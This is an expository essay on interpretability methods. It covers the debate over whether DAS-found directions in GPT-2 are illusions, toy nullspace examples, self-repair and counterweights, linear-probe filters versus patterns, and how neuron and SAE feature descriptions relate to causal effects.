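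This result depends on leaving the rowspace part at its original length of 0.447. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and a shorter vector makes the patch too small to match the two projections. If we rescale the rowspace part to length one, its dot product with the difference is 1.789, and the patch adds 1.789 × (0, 0.894, 0.447) = (0, 1.6, 0.8). The output is then 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so patching along the rowspace part preserves the whole effect.

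The original code rescales both parts, as a footnote in the reply acknowledges. This makes the illusory effect smaller, although the footnote claims it makes the effect larger because both lengths are below one. Dividing a vector by a length below one makes it longer, so the rowspace patch has a larger effect and the gap between it and the full patch closes. The mistake may come from putting the rescaled parts into the reply's formula for that gap, (v_null·Δ)(w₂·v_row), which would raise the result from 3.2 to 8. But the formula gives the gap only if the two parts add up to the original direction, and after rescaling they don't.

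The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. The table gives the results for both directions, with patches from 5 into 1 and separations for inputs of 1 and −1.

| | Correct direction, (0, 0, 1) | Misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, whole direction patched | 5 | 5 |
| Output, rowspace part at its original length | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Output, rowspace part rescaled | 5 | 5 |
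| Projections onto rescaled nullspace part | ±0.894 | ±0.548 |
| Projections onto rescaled rowspace part | ±0.447 | ±0.447 |

The test fails to identify the misleading direction with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one keeps 20%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. With rescaling, the test can't distinguish them.

The conclusion that Wu and colleagues wanted, that a correct direction can count as an illusion, also has better support than the 20% figure. The correct direction has another split:

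(0, 0, 1) = (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) + (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

These two parts are also orthogonal. The gain along (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, so that part is disconnected. Every hidden activation (x, 0, x) has zero projection onto (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the gain along it is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so that part is dormant. A patch along the correct direction therefore gets all of its difference from a disconnected part and all of its gain from a dormant part, which meets the full definition of the illusion without any choice about rescaling. In this network, the definition fits both the correct direction and the incorrect one.

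### Why a real MLP is different

In the toy network the output is a single number, so the rowspace is a line. Every direction that can affect the output therefore has the same rowspace part after rescaling, apart from its sign, and patching that part has the same effect as replacing the whole hidden layer. The rescaled test could never have distinguished between two such directions. In GPT-2 small, the rowspace of W_out has 768 dimensions, so the rowspace part of one direction can be nearly dormant while that of another carries a signal.

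The toy network also has the real signal, h₃, in the same layer as the misleading direction, whereas in GPT-2 small the real signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that, as a result, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole layer in the toy network, while in GPT-2 small the FLDDs of the direction and the layer are 46.7% and −8%.

We can repair the example by moving h₃ out of the layer. The layer then contains only h₁ and h₂, with output weights 0 and 2, and x reaches the output separately. The nullspace is the h₁ axis and the rowspace is the h₂ axis. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 raises h₂ from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output and gives 5, as before. Patching only the rowspace part, rescaled or not, leaves the output at 1 because h₂ is zero on every input. The test now correctly identifies the direction as misleading,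 in the arrangement that resembles the case it was designed for.

A useful test must also pass directions that a layer really uses. Suppose an MLP transmits the difference Δ between its activations on two prompts, and v points exactly along Δ. Patching along v then has the same effect as replacing the layer's whole activation. Patching along the rescaled rowspace part of v keeps all of this effect, because it carries over the entire rowspace part of Δ and W_out ignores the rest. This is true for a W_out of any size. Without rescaling, the same direction would lose much of its effect and could look like an illusion, so the original code's convention of rescaling is correct.

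The histograms do not provide that protection. If Δ had no particular alignment with W_out, about three quarters of its squared length would lie in the nullspace, because the nullspace has about three quarters of the dimensions. The nullspace part of v would then separate the prompts about 1.7 (√3) times as widely as the rowspace part. A faithful direction in an MLP of this shape could easily produce a pair of histograms in which the nullspace part separates the prompts more widely.

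For v_MLP the gap is probably much larger than that. Write s_n and s_r for the separations along its rescaled nullspace and rowspace parts, whose lengths before rescaling were about 0.65 and 0.75. Patching along v_MLP moves the activation along the rescaled rowspace part by

0.75 × (0.65 s_n + 0.75 s_r)

We estimate from the patching results that this is about 3.5 times s_r, which makes s_n about six times s_r. The estimate assumes that the later layers respond in proportion and that averages over prompts behave like a single pair. A ratio of six is more suspicious than one of 1.7, but no particular ratio is enough to establish an illusion, because a direction can be faithful without pointing along Δ. Since we learned the ratio from the patching results, the histograms serve mainly as a check on them.

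### Half of the logit difference, but 4% of the answers

Wu and colleagues also doubt that there was an effect to explain, because patching v_MLP flipped only 4.2% of the answers. In their own work on Alpaca, a larger language model, they had found interchange intervention accuracies of around 85% on a reasoning task. They argue that the FLDD made 4.2% look like a success.

The example in the objection is a model that gives the right name a probability of 0.505. If a patch lowers this to 0.5025, with the remaining probability on the other name in both cases, the logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The FLDD is 50%, but the model's behaviour has hardly changed. The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that an FLDD means little unless we know the logit difference before the patch.

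For v_MLP, we do know that the logit difference was about 3.3 before the patch. If we count only the two names, the patch raised the wrong name's probability from under 4% to about 15%. That is a substantial change, even though the right name still has the higher probability nearly every time. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size would together reliably change the answer.

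The best evidence for their side comes from the reply itself. Wu and colleagues trained DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately and got 0% accuracy every time, even for heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had already identified as sources of the name-order information. When Wu and colleagues trained on all the layer's heads but one, leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered accuracy the most. Yet these two heads together reached less than 20%. Wu and colleagues sensibly concluded that the information is spread over many heads. Near-zero accuracy for one component therefore cannot show that it contains nothing relevant, and neither can the 4% for the MLP.

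Still, a researcher who scored DAS by accuracy would have looked in the right place. In the replication by Wu and colleagues, DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the combined output of that layer's attention heads, 4% in the MLP's hidden activations, and 0% in the MLP's input and output. Nobody would conclude from these numbers that the MLP stores the order of the names, and nobody in the dispute believes that it does. They disagree about whether DAS would have misled anyone, which depends on the score used. A researcher using accuracy probably would not have been misled. But logit differences are common in this field because they register partial contributions, and by that measure a single direction that removes almost half of the model's preference would look like an important discovery.

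An average FLDD above 100% also doesn't guarantee that a patch makes the model prefer the wrong name in most cases, although Makelov and colleagues write that it indicates this. A few large reversals can outweigh many failures. Patching v_grad had an average FLDD of 111.5%, but the model answered with the wrong name in only 45.1% of cases. Some of the shortfall may also come from prompts on which a third word had the highest logit.

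A second experiment in the original paper avoids the problem of low accuracy. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, covering eight kinds of relation. For each pair, they used DAS to train a direction that would make the model complete one fact with the object of the other. Patching along these directions often succeeded, but patching only their rowspace parts or replacing the whole MLP activation did not. Wu and colleagues reject the design because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair. They argue that such a direction may represent only "return the other prompt's answer" and would be unlikely to work on other facts.

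That is a fair criticism of any claim that these directions represent facts, but it doesn't explain why the directions stop working without their nullspace parts, since the comparison used the same pair of facts throughout. Overfitting can explain how DAS found an effective direction, but not how the patch changes the answer. The evidence is still incomplete, because the name-order direction works on held-out prompts but seldom changes the answer, while the fact directions often change the answer but were not tested on held-out facts. A direction that often changed the answer on held-out examples, and still depended on its nullspace part, would make the case much stronger.

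### Axes, cancellation and the word "illusion"

Wu and colleagues' more basic objection is that the toy network has no single correct description. They replace the axes for h₁ and h₂ with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and leave h₃ unchanged. The three hidden units then contribute x, −x and x to the output, so the network computes x − x + x. We can say that h₃ holds the input, or that the misleading direction holds it and another direction cancels it.

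Makelov and colleagues anticipated this kind of argument, but their objection does not quite answer it. They objected that such a rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix different components. That is true of the rotation they considered, which mixes all three hidden units. But the rotation in this argument mixes only h₁ and h₂, whose counterparts in GPT-2 small are both inside the MLP, so it does not mix different components.

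Rotating the axes for the MLP's hidden activations does not move the nullspace, so v_MLP has the same nullspace part, of the same length, and removing it from the patch has the same effect. The choice of axes only affects whether we describe the layer as idle or as holding two active subspaces that cancel. Wu and colleagues accept that the results of patching experiments are often consistent with several such descriptions. They suggest testing more of the hidden representations to rule some out, but expect that a sufficiently complex model will still have more than one fully correct description.

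We therefore need reasons from outside the experiment to prefer the explanation that the MLP layer is idle. Besides the result with random weights, Makelov and colleagues cite other researchers' findings about attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads contribute most in tasks that rearrange material from the prompt, such as IOI, while MLPs have been found to matter mainly for recalling facts and common word pairs. An MLP layer unrelated to name order is consistent with this pattern, but the pattern is generalised from a limited number of studies, and this layer could be an exception.

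Wu and colleagues would drop the word "illusion". Real inputs produce activations in only part of the activation space, which in the toy network is the line through (1, 0, 1). That part has no reason to be orthogonal to the nullspace of the next map, so even a faithful direction will usually have a nonzero component in the nullspace. They agree that directions like v_MLP will be common in MLPs, but call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They would be interested in a well-supported example as evidence of latent causal structure, meaning something the network can do even if it normally doesn't.

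They also state that interchange interventions stay within the set of activations that real inputs produce. This is true when we replace a whole activation, but not when we patch a single direction. In the toy network, patching the misleading direction from 5 into 1 gives the hidden units (3, 2, 1), and patching the correct direction gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces either set of values. An unnatural hidden activation is therefore a poor sign of an illusion. Makelov and colleagues have a better reason to suspect one, because the patch pushed the MLP's output outside its usual range along a direction that the name movers respond to.

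Whether v_MLP is an illusion depends on what someone claims about it. The patch shows that moving the activation along v_MLP can change the answer. But the 13.5% for the rowspace part and the −8% for the whole layer both count against the claim that GPT-2 small normally uses v_MLP to keep track of the names. Tanyel and Ayvaz regard the choice between "illusion" and "latent structure" as a question of interpretation that replacing the whole activation cannot settle. The replacement does show how much of the effect the network itself produces at that point.

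## Why can a direction that separates two groups have no effect on the output?

The nullspace part of v_MLP separates ABB from BAB prompts, but W_out maps it to zero, so it cannot affect the output. Even when a separating direction is connected to the output, changing it can make little difference, or a difference that the researcher isn't measuring. The histograms may look the same in all three cases.

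### Later layers do not read the direction

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, a and b, and later layers use only a − b. The component outputs (5, 4) and (7, 6) on two French prompts, and (1, 0) and (3, 2) on two English ones. Along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the French prompts project to 6.4 and 9.2 and the English ones to 0.7 and 3.5, so the direction separates the languages. But a − b is 1 on all four prompts. Moving an activation along (1, 1)/√2 changes a and b by the same amount, so a − b stays the same and the later layers are unaffected.

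A direction that later layers don't read can still track something, often because of a shared cause. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with ice cream. People buy more ice cream in hot weather, which also comes with strong ultraviolet light that causes sunburn. Suppose a town has 200 ice cream sales and 80 sunburns on a hot day, and 50 sales and 20 sunburns on a cool one. Sales then predict the number of sunburns perfectly, but closing the ice cream shop on the hot day would still leave 80 people sunburnt. Similarly, two directions in a transformer can derive from the same property of the prompt while later layers read only one of them. The unread direction then predicts the output as well as the other does.

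### Why MLPs should contain many unused correlates

An MLP takes in the whole residual stream, including information passed between other components. Makelov and colleagues found that W_in in GPT-2 small has full rank, so it maps no direction of its input to zero. The nonlinearity can still remove information.

To find out how much survives, they ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and collected 2,000 hidden activations from an MLP layer. They picked a random direction in the residual stream just before the layer and trained a linear regression to predict the projection onto that direction from the hidden activations. They repeated this for every layer with different random directions. On held-out data, the regressions explained 71% of the variance on average (R² = 0.71 ± 0.17), and all did better than chance.

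A random direction overlaps a little with every direction along which the residual stream varies a lot, so this result mostly shows that MLPs pass on large variations. To test small variations, the team shifted the residual stream forwards or backwards along a random direction and trained a classifier to tell from the hidden activations which way they had shifted it. The classifier was right 87% of the time when the shift was one hundredth of the typical length of a residual stream vector, and 69% of the time when it was one ten-thousandth.

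An unused correlate can sit in the nullspace of W_out, which takes up at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions, only if the information survives there. Makelov and colleagues took sets of four activations and computed the dot product of two of their differences, (x₁ − x₂)·(x₃ − x₄), before the nonlinearity and again after the nonlinearity and a projection onto the nullspace. The earlier values predicted the later ones with an R² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except the first. They also proved that if the later values were exactly proportional to the earlier ones, any groups that a linear classifier could separate before the nonlinearity would remain separable in the nullspace. Because the relationship is only approximate, the proof gives a reason to expect separation there but doesn't guarantee it.

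If an early layer writes the order of the names for a late layer to use, the hidden activations of the MLPs in between will probably separate by name order whether or not those MLPs use it. Such a separation is therefore weak evidence that an MLP uses the information.

### Copies and cancelling effects

A direction can also have no measurable effect even though later layers read it. Suppose the model holds the same property in two places, h₁ and h₂, which are both 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and the output is the larger of the two. In the first group, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. The result also depends on which way we patch. In the second group, raising h₁ alone to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

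If the model instead adds up ten copies, each with a weight of 0.1, removing one lowers the output from 1 to 0.9, an effect that a noisy experiment could easily miss.

Copies of the same information make one result from Zhao and colleagues hard to interpret. They studied a small transformer trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to extract a set of features that reproduced 85.18% of the model's predictions. Removing a feature changed this figure by only 0.01 percentage points on average. They take such results as a sign that the features merely correlate with the predictions. But if several features carry the same information, removing them one at a time would have little effect even if the model used them all. Features that they trained to have a large effect reproduced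 88.78% of the predictions, and removing one changed this by 11.06 points. This shows that high-impact features existed, but it doesn't explain why the PCA features had so little impact.

A direction can also have no net effect because it affects the output by two routes that cancel. Suppose it affects the output directly with a gain of 1 and through the next layer with a gain of −1. A patch that moves the activation by 3 along this direction adds 3 to the output directly and subtracts 3 through the next layer, so the output doesn't change. We would see the direct effect only if we held the next layer's output fixed.

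Partial cancellation appears to be common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they studied, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the contributions are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. They also found a subspace in which the next layer fully reverses the change, so a direction in that subspace could separate two groups widely at one layer and no longer separate them at the next. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the finding does not support the idea that subspaces cancel inside its layer 8 MLP.

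A patch's effects on individual prompts can cancel out when they are averaged. If the patch raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is zero. A researcher who reports only the mean without checking the individual effects will miss this.

### Effects on another score or another token

Experimenters usually measure a single quantity, such as the logit difference between two names, and a direction can have a large effect on what the model writes without changing that quantity. Suppose a direction represents how likely the next word is to be a name, and moving along it adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John". The logit difference stays at 3.5, so the FLDD is 0%. But if "Mary" started with a probability of 49%, as in the average IOI prompt, it would now have about 86%, because the logits of both names rose relative to those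 of all other words.

The effect can also come later in the text. For example, an activation at a line break might differ by 1.5 between two groups of prompts but have no influence on the next word. If an attention head five words later reads it with a gain of 2, a patch would change the logits there by 3. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that models gather information at punctuation marks because tokens can attend only to earlier positions, so the end of a clause is the first place where all of the clause's information is available. This is a conjecture, although they cite other work that found that models use line breaks to plan the words to come. A researcher who experimented on such a token and scored only the next word could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

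### A saturated nonlinearity

Suppose a neuron in a later MLP receives an input of −4 for one group and −8 for the other. GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, turns −4 into about −0.0001 and −8 into almost exactly zero. These outputs are nearly the same, so patching between the groups has almost no effect. An input of 1 would have given an output of 0.84.

The gain in this case depends on the activation's starting value. At −4 the slope of the nonlinearity is about −0.0005, so a gradient measured there would suggest that the direction has no effect on the output, even though a large enough change in the activation would show an effect.

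This direction separates the groups perfectly but is dormant by the formal definition. In a linear model, a direction that separates two groups widely can't be dormant. If it has any gain, the swap has an effect, and if it has none, it is disconnected. With nonlinearities, a direction can separate the groups widely and still be dormant.

### No effect, or an effect that other components hide

A component can appear to matter less than it does in a normal run if other components compensate when it is removed. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit difference, and a backup component normally adds nothing but adds 1.5 when the first is missing. Removing the first component then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. This is the correct effect of removal, but it greatly understates the 2 that the component contributes in a normal run.

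McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, while it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect by converting its output straight into logits, and its total effect by patching in the layer's output from another prompt. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer might also disrupt later layers. But the total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts, and the two measures had little correlation outside the late layers.

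They traced the difference to changes in later layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the model's preferred answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's score, also lowered it less. The compensation was partial, so removing a layer still did some damage on average.

Backups can be hard to find because they seem unimportant while the main components are working. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified eight backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, which picks out the eight backups only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.60). Ranking the heads by how much their importance grows after the three main name movers are removed raises the AUROC to 0.94.

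It is less clear that these components switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair comes from "counterweights", which oppose a signal whenever it is present. Suppose a component adds 2 and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the component adds, for a total of 1. Removing the component also removes the counterweight's −1, so the output falls by 1 instead of 2. This looks like a repair of 1, but no backup has switched on. The counterweight has stopped cancelling part of the signal, and the fall of 1 correctly measures the component's net effect.

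A single removal can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps. In four instruction-tuned models, they gradually moved a few important neurons from their values on a true statement to their values on the matching false one, or the reverse. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should show a flat contribution at first and then a rising one, while a counterweight's contribution should change linearly. For 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and lines fitted to three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between with a median error of 9% of the range. Of those 68 directions, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

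Constant opposition explains these results better than switching on does for many of the components studied. However, the 81 directions were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components. An ablation may also push the signal beyond its normal range, where the response levelled off.

In other cases the compensation has several sources. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten attention heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, changes elsewhere restored 0.97 logits. Increased contributions from other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of this. The other 0.46 came from the final normalisation and from counterweights, here heads that suppress the model's current prediction, which suppressed it less after the removal. Some of the 0.51 could also come from unidentified counterweights, since an increase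 after a removal doesn't show which kind of component produced it.

### Directions with little separation and a large effect

Conversely, a direction can matter even when the two groups' histograms overlap. The effect of a patch is the gain times the difference between the projections, so a small difference can be enough if the gain is large. The table gives four invented directions in a linear model. For each, the average projection over both groups is 1 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.5.

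| Direction | Difference between group means | Separation in standard deviations | Gain | Average effect of patching between groups | Average effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wide separation, high gain | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| B: wide separation, low gain | 2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| C: narrow separation, high gain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| D: narrow separation, low gain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.002 | −0.01 |

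We can't distinguish A from B, or C from D, by their histograms. We would also choose B over C if we relied on histograms, although patching C has 50 times the effect. Comparing the groups also misses C's effect within each group. Two random prompts from the same group typically differ by about 0.7 along C, so swapping their values changes the output by about 3.5, more than the average effect of patching between the groups.

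Wide separation and high gain sometimes occur together. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed one or two neurons in each model because true and false statements separated most sharply there. These neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict, but the researchers needed interventions to establish that.

A direction can matter because of its average value. In the last column of the table, setting C to zero changes the output as much as setting A to zero, although the groups hardly differ along C. This can happen even when the groups don't differ along the direction at all. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x + c), where x is −2 for one group and −1 for the other, and c is 3 on every prompt. The outputs are 1 and 2. If we set c to zero, both outputs become 0 and the neuron no longer distinguishes the groups. Patching c between prompts has no effect because c is always 3, so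 c also meets the definition of dormant. Removing a dormant direction can therefore still change the output.

### A classifier's weights and the pattern in the data

A direction can also help a model tell two groups apart even if the groups are identical along it. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when using classifiers to locate brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. One records the signal s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor. If s is 1 or −1 and d is 3 or −3, there are four possible measurements.

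| Signal s | Distractor d | x₁ = s + d | x₂ = d | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The second channel takes the values 3 and −3 in both groups, so its histograms are identical. The first channel separates the groups poorly because the distractor is three times as large as the signal. But x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). Someone who assumed that every channel with a large weight contains the signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel does.

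Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, and the trace that the signal leaves in the measurements a pattern. In this example the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), since changing s changes only the first channel. For a single linear filter w, we can find the direction of the pattern by multiplying w by the covariance matrix Σ of the data, which records how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together:

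Σw = [ 10 9 ; 9 9 ] (1, −1) = (1, 0)

The two vectors are guaranteed to point the same way only if the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally. Haufe and colleagues also describe a case in which the class has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel and 0.04 with the second, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

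Both points apply to transformers. If a later layer computes x₁ − x₂, increasing x₂ by one lowers the output by one, even though the groups don't differ along x₂. Replacing x₂ with its average, zero, changes the output to x₁, which has the wrong sign in two of the four cases. A researcher who kept only the directions along which the groups differ would therefore discard x₂, which the model needs to get the sign right.

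A linear probe's weight vector is a filter for extracting a property from the activations, and it may give a neuron a large weight only because that neuron helps cancel noise. The weights can be converted into a pattern, like the difference between the two group means, which shows where the property appears in the activations. But the conversion uses only the data and the probe, not the model's later weights, so it doesn't show what the later layers read.

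### How strongly a model represents something, and how much it matters

Researchers often look first at the directions with the most variance, partly because those are the easiest to find. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show how misleading this can be in *Representation biases*. They trained a small network to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and another that was a complicated nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly, including on inputs it had not seen.

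In the last hidden layer, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%, even though the next step for both was a linear classification. If each property occupied a single direction, a tenfold difference in variance would mean that the projections for the easy one were about 3.2 times (√10) as spread out. The output weights can compensate with a gain 3.2 times as high for the hard property, which would give both directions the same effect on their outputs.

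A plot of the main directions of variance showed clear clusters for the easy property and little sign of the hard one. Even neurons that carried information about the hard property tended to respond more strongly to the easy one, so labelling neurons by their strongest response would miss that the network also computes the hard property.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives two main reasons for the imbalance. First, the network learns easy properties first, and whatever it learns first tends to take up more of the variance. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap. Second, there are more ways to compute a nonlinear property, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. One such property in the original experiments is whether a sum is odd or even. Similar biases appeared in transformers.

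The high-variance directions still matter, because the easy property that dominated the activations also determined one of the network's two answers. But variance doesn't reliably rank directions by importance, and what remains after the strongest directions isn't necessarily noise. Ignoring variance wouldn't help either, because most of the remaining dimensions in this network are irrelevant to its answers.

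Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme case in which the activations might show no recognisable pattern at all. Homomorphic encryption lets a system compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate value looks meaningless to someone without the key, but the computation still gives the right answer. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that neural networks work like this, but the example shows that a system can use a piece of information at every step even if no simple direction separates its internal states by that information.

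## Do neurons that track a concept affect what the model does with it?

Groups of neurons that respond to a concept usually affect what the model does with it more than random groups do, but we can infer little about a single neuron's effect from its response. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence for both points. Wu and colleagues cite it for the claim that neurons can correlate strongly with a concept yet have little or no effect on the model's predictions.

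### Explanations written by GPT-4

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five containing the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

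A neuron's description can score high despite large errors. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on "2000" but not on "2001", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this lowers the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

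They therefore tested 300 of the high-scoring neurons on text designed to expose such errors. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit each description, and they searched a large corpus for passages that activated each neuron. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions (the precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, compared with zero when they paired the descriptions with random neurons.

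Some of the errors had a pattern. The "days of the week" neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days of the week that didn't follow "on". A neuron for "small or minor changes" responded about as strongly to words like "major" and "enormous".

The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. Bills and colleagues had claimed only that a high-scoring description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Whether weaker activations should count depends on how much they affect the output.

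In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how individual neurons affect the predictions of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Each neuron in this model is a filter that scans the whole image. Oikarinen and Weng set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the accuracy and loss changed on each test image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

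| Images, from the highest activation down | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images each had more than eight times the effect of an average image, but they were only 0.03% of the total. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a description based on its top images would have left out the dogs. The proportions may differ in language models, but an explanation that covers only the strongest activations could still miss most of what a neuron does.

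### Patching neurons chosen in three ways

To measure effects, Huang and colleagues wrote prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with answers that depend on the concept. For locations, one prompt was "The capital of Canada is", which should lead to "Ottawa". For verbs, "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" should lead to "played". Other tasks involved numbers, people's names, dates and plurals. For each task, they made 256 pairs of prompts that differed only in the word for the concept, and patched neuron activations from one prompt into the other. They scored the patches by IIA, so a patch succeeded only if the model gave the other prompt's answer.

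They ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by the GPT-4 score of explanations that matched the concept, and by how strongly the neurons responded to the concept's tokens compared with other tokens. They then patched the top 1% of each ranking, the top 6%, and so on up to 100%.

Neurons with high explanation scores did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did better. The neurons ranked highest by their response to the tokens did far better than both groups across the tasks, including numbers. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for about 80% of the effect. But 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

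The study therefore supports a narrower claim than Wu and colleagues draw from it. It shows that a high explanation score is no reason to expect a neuron to have an effect. However, the score turned out to be a poor measure of whether a neuron tracks the concept, so these neurons are weak examples of strong correlation without effect. Ranking neurons by their response to tokens measures correlation more directly and, without any interventions, identified the neurons that had an effect. This is evidence against any general claim that correlation is uninformative about effects.

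That success is limited evidence because Huang and colleagues computed the ranking on the test prompts themselves, which gave it an advantage over scores computed on other text. The clearest result also comes from the first layer, where neurons can respond to little besides the token itself.

The negative result for single neurons has two limits. IIA does not count any effect too small to change the answer, as was the case for single attention heads in the IOI task. The patches also swapped one member of a concept for another, such as Canada for France. A neuron that responded equally to every country would have the same value in both prompts, so patching it would do nothing, even if the model relied on it to identify the word as a country. The test shows whether neurons carry the difference between members of a concept, which is a stronger claim than most of the explanations made.

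### Responding to a concept and producing it

What activates a feature can differ from what the feature makes the model output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately for SAE features from Gemma 2, a family of Google language models. They first multiplied each feature's direction by the model's final matrix, which gives the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if it went straight to the output. A feature's input score is the fraction of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list increased.

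Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and the pattern was reversed in the last third. A layer 8 feature that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A layer 22 feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately made the model write about hair.

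A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature acted through later layers that predict what usually follows the word. The distinction between input and output features is therefore mostly about what kind of effect to expect.

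The difference between tracking a concept and affecting the output matters for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the model's text towards a concept. Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times as effective, but that compares their results with another team's published scores. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, the strictest filter raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times).

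*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) measured how well the inputs that activate a feature predict its effect. A language model described each feature from one of three sources: the text that activates it, the tokens its direction promotes, or the tokens whose logits change when the feature is amplified. The same model then read a description and three sets of generated text, one written while that feature was amplified and two while random other features were. It had to pick the set that matched the description, so chance accuracy was one third.

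For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2, descriptions based on activating text led to the right choice 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on promoted tokens and 54.9% for those based on changed logits. Knowing what activates a feature therefore helps predict its effect, but output-based descriptions help more. Combining the kinds of description worked best, at about 66%.

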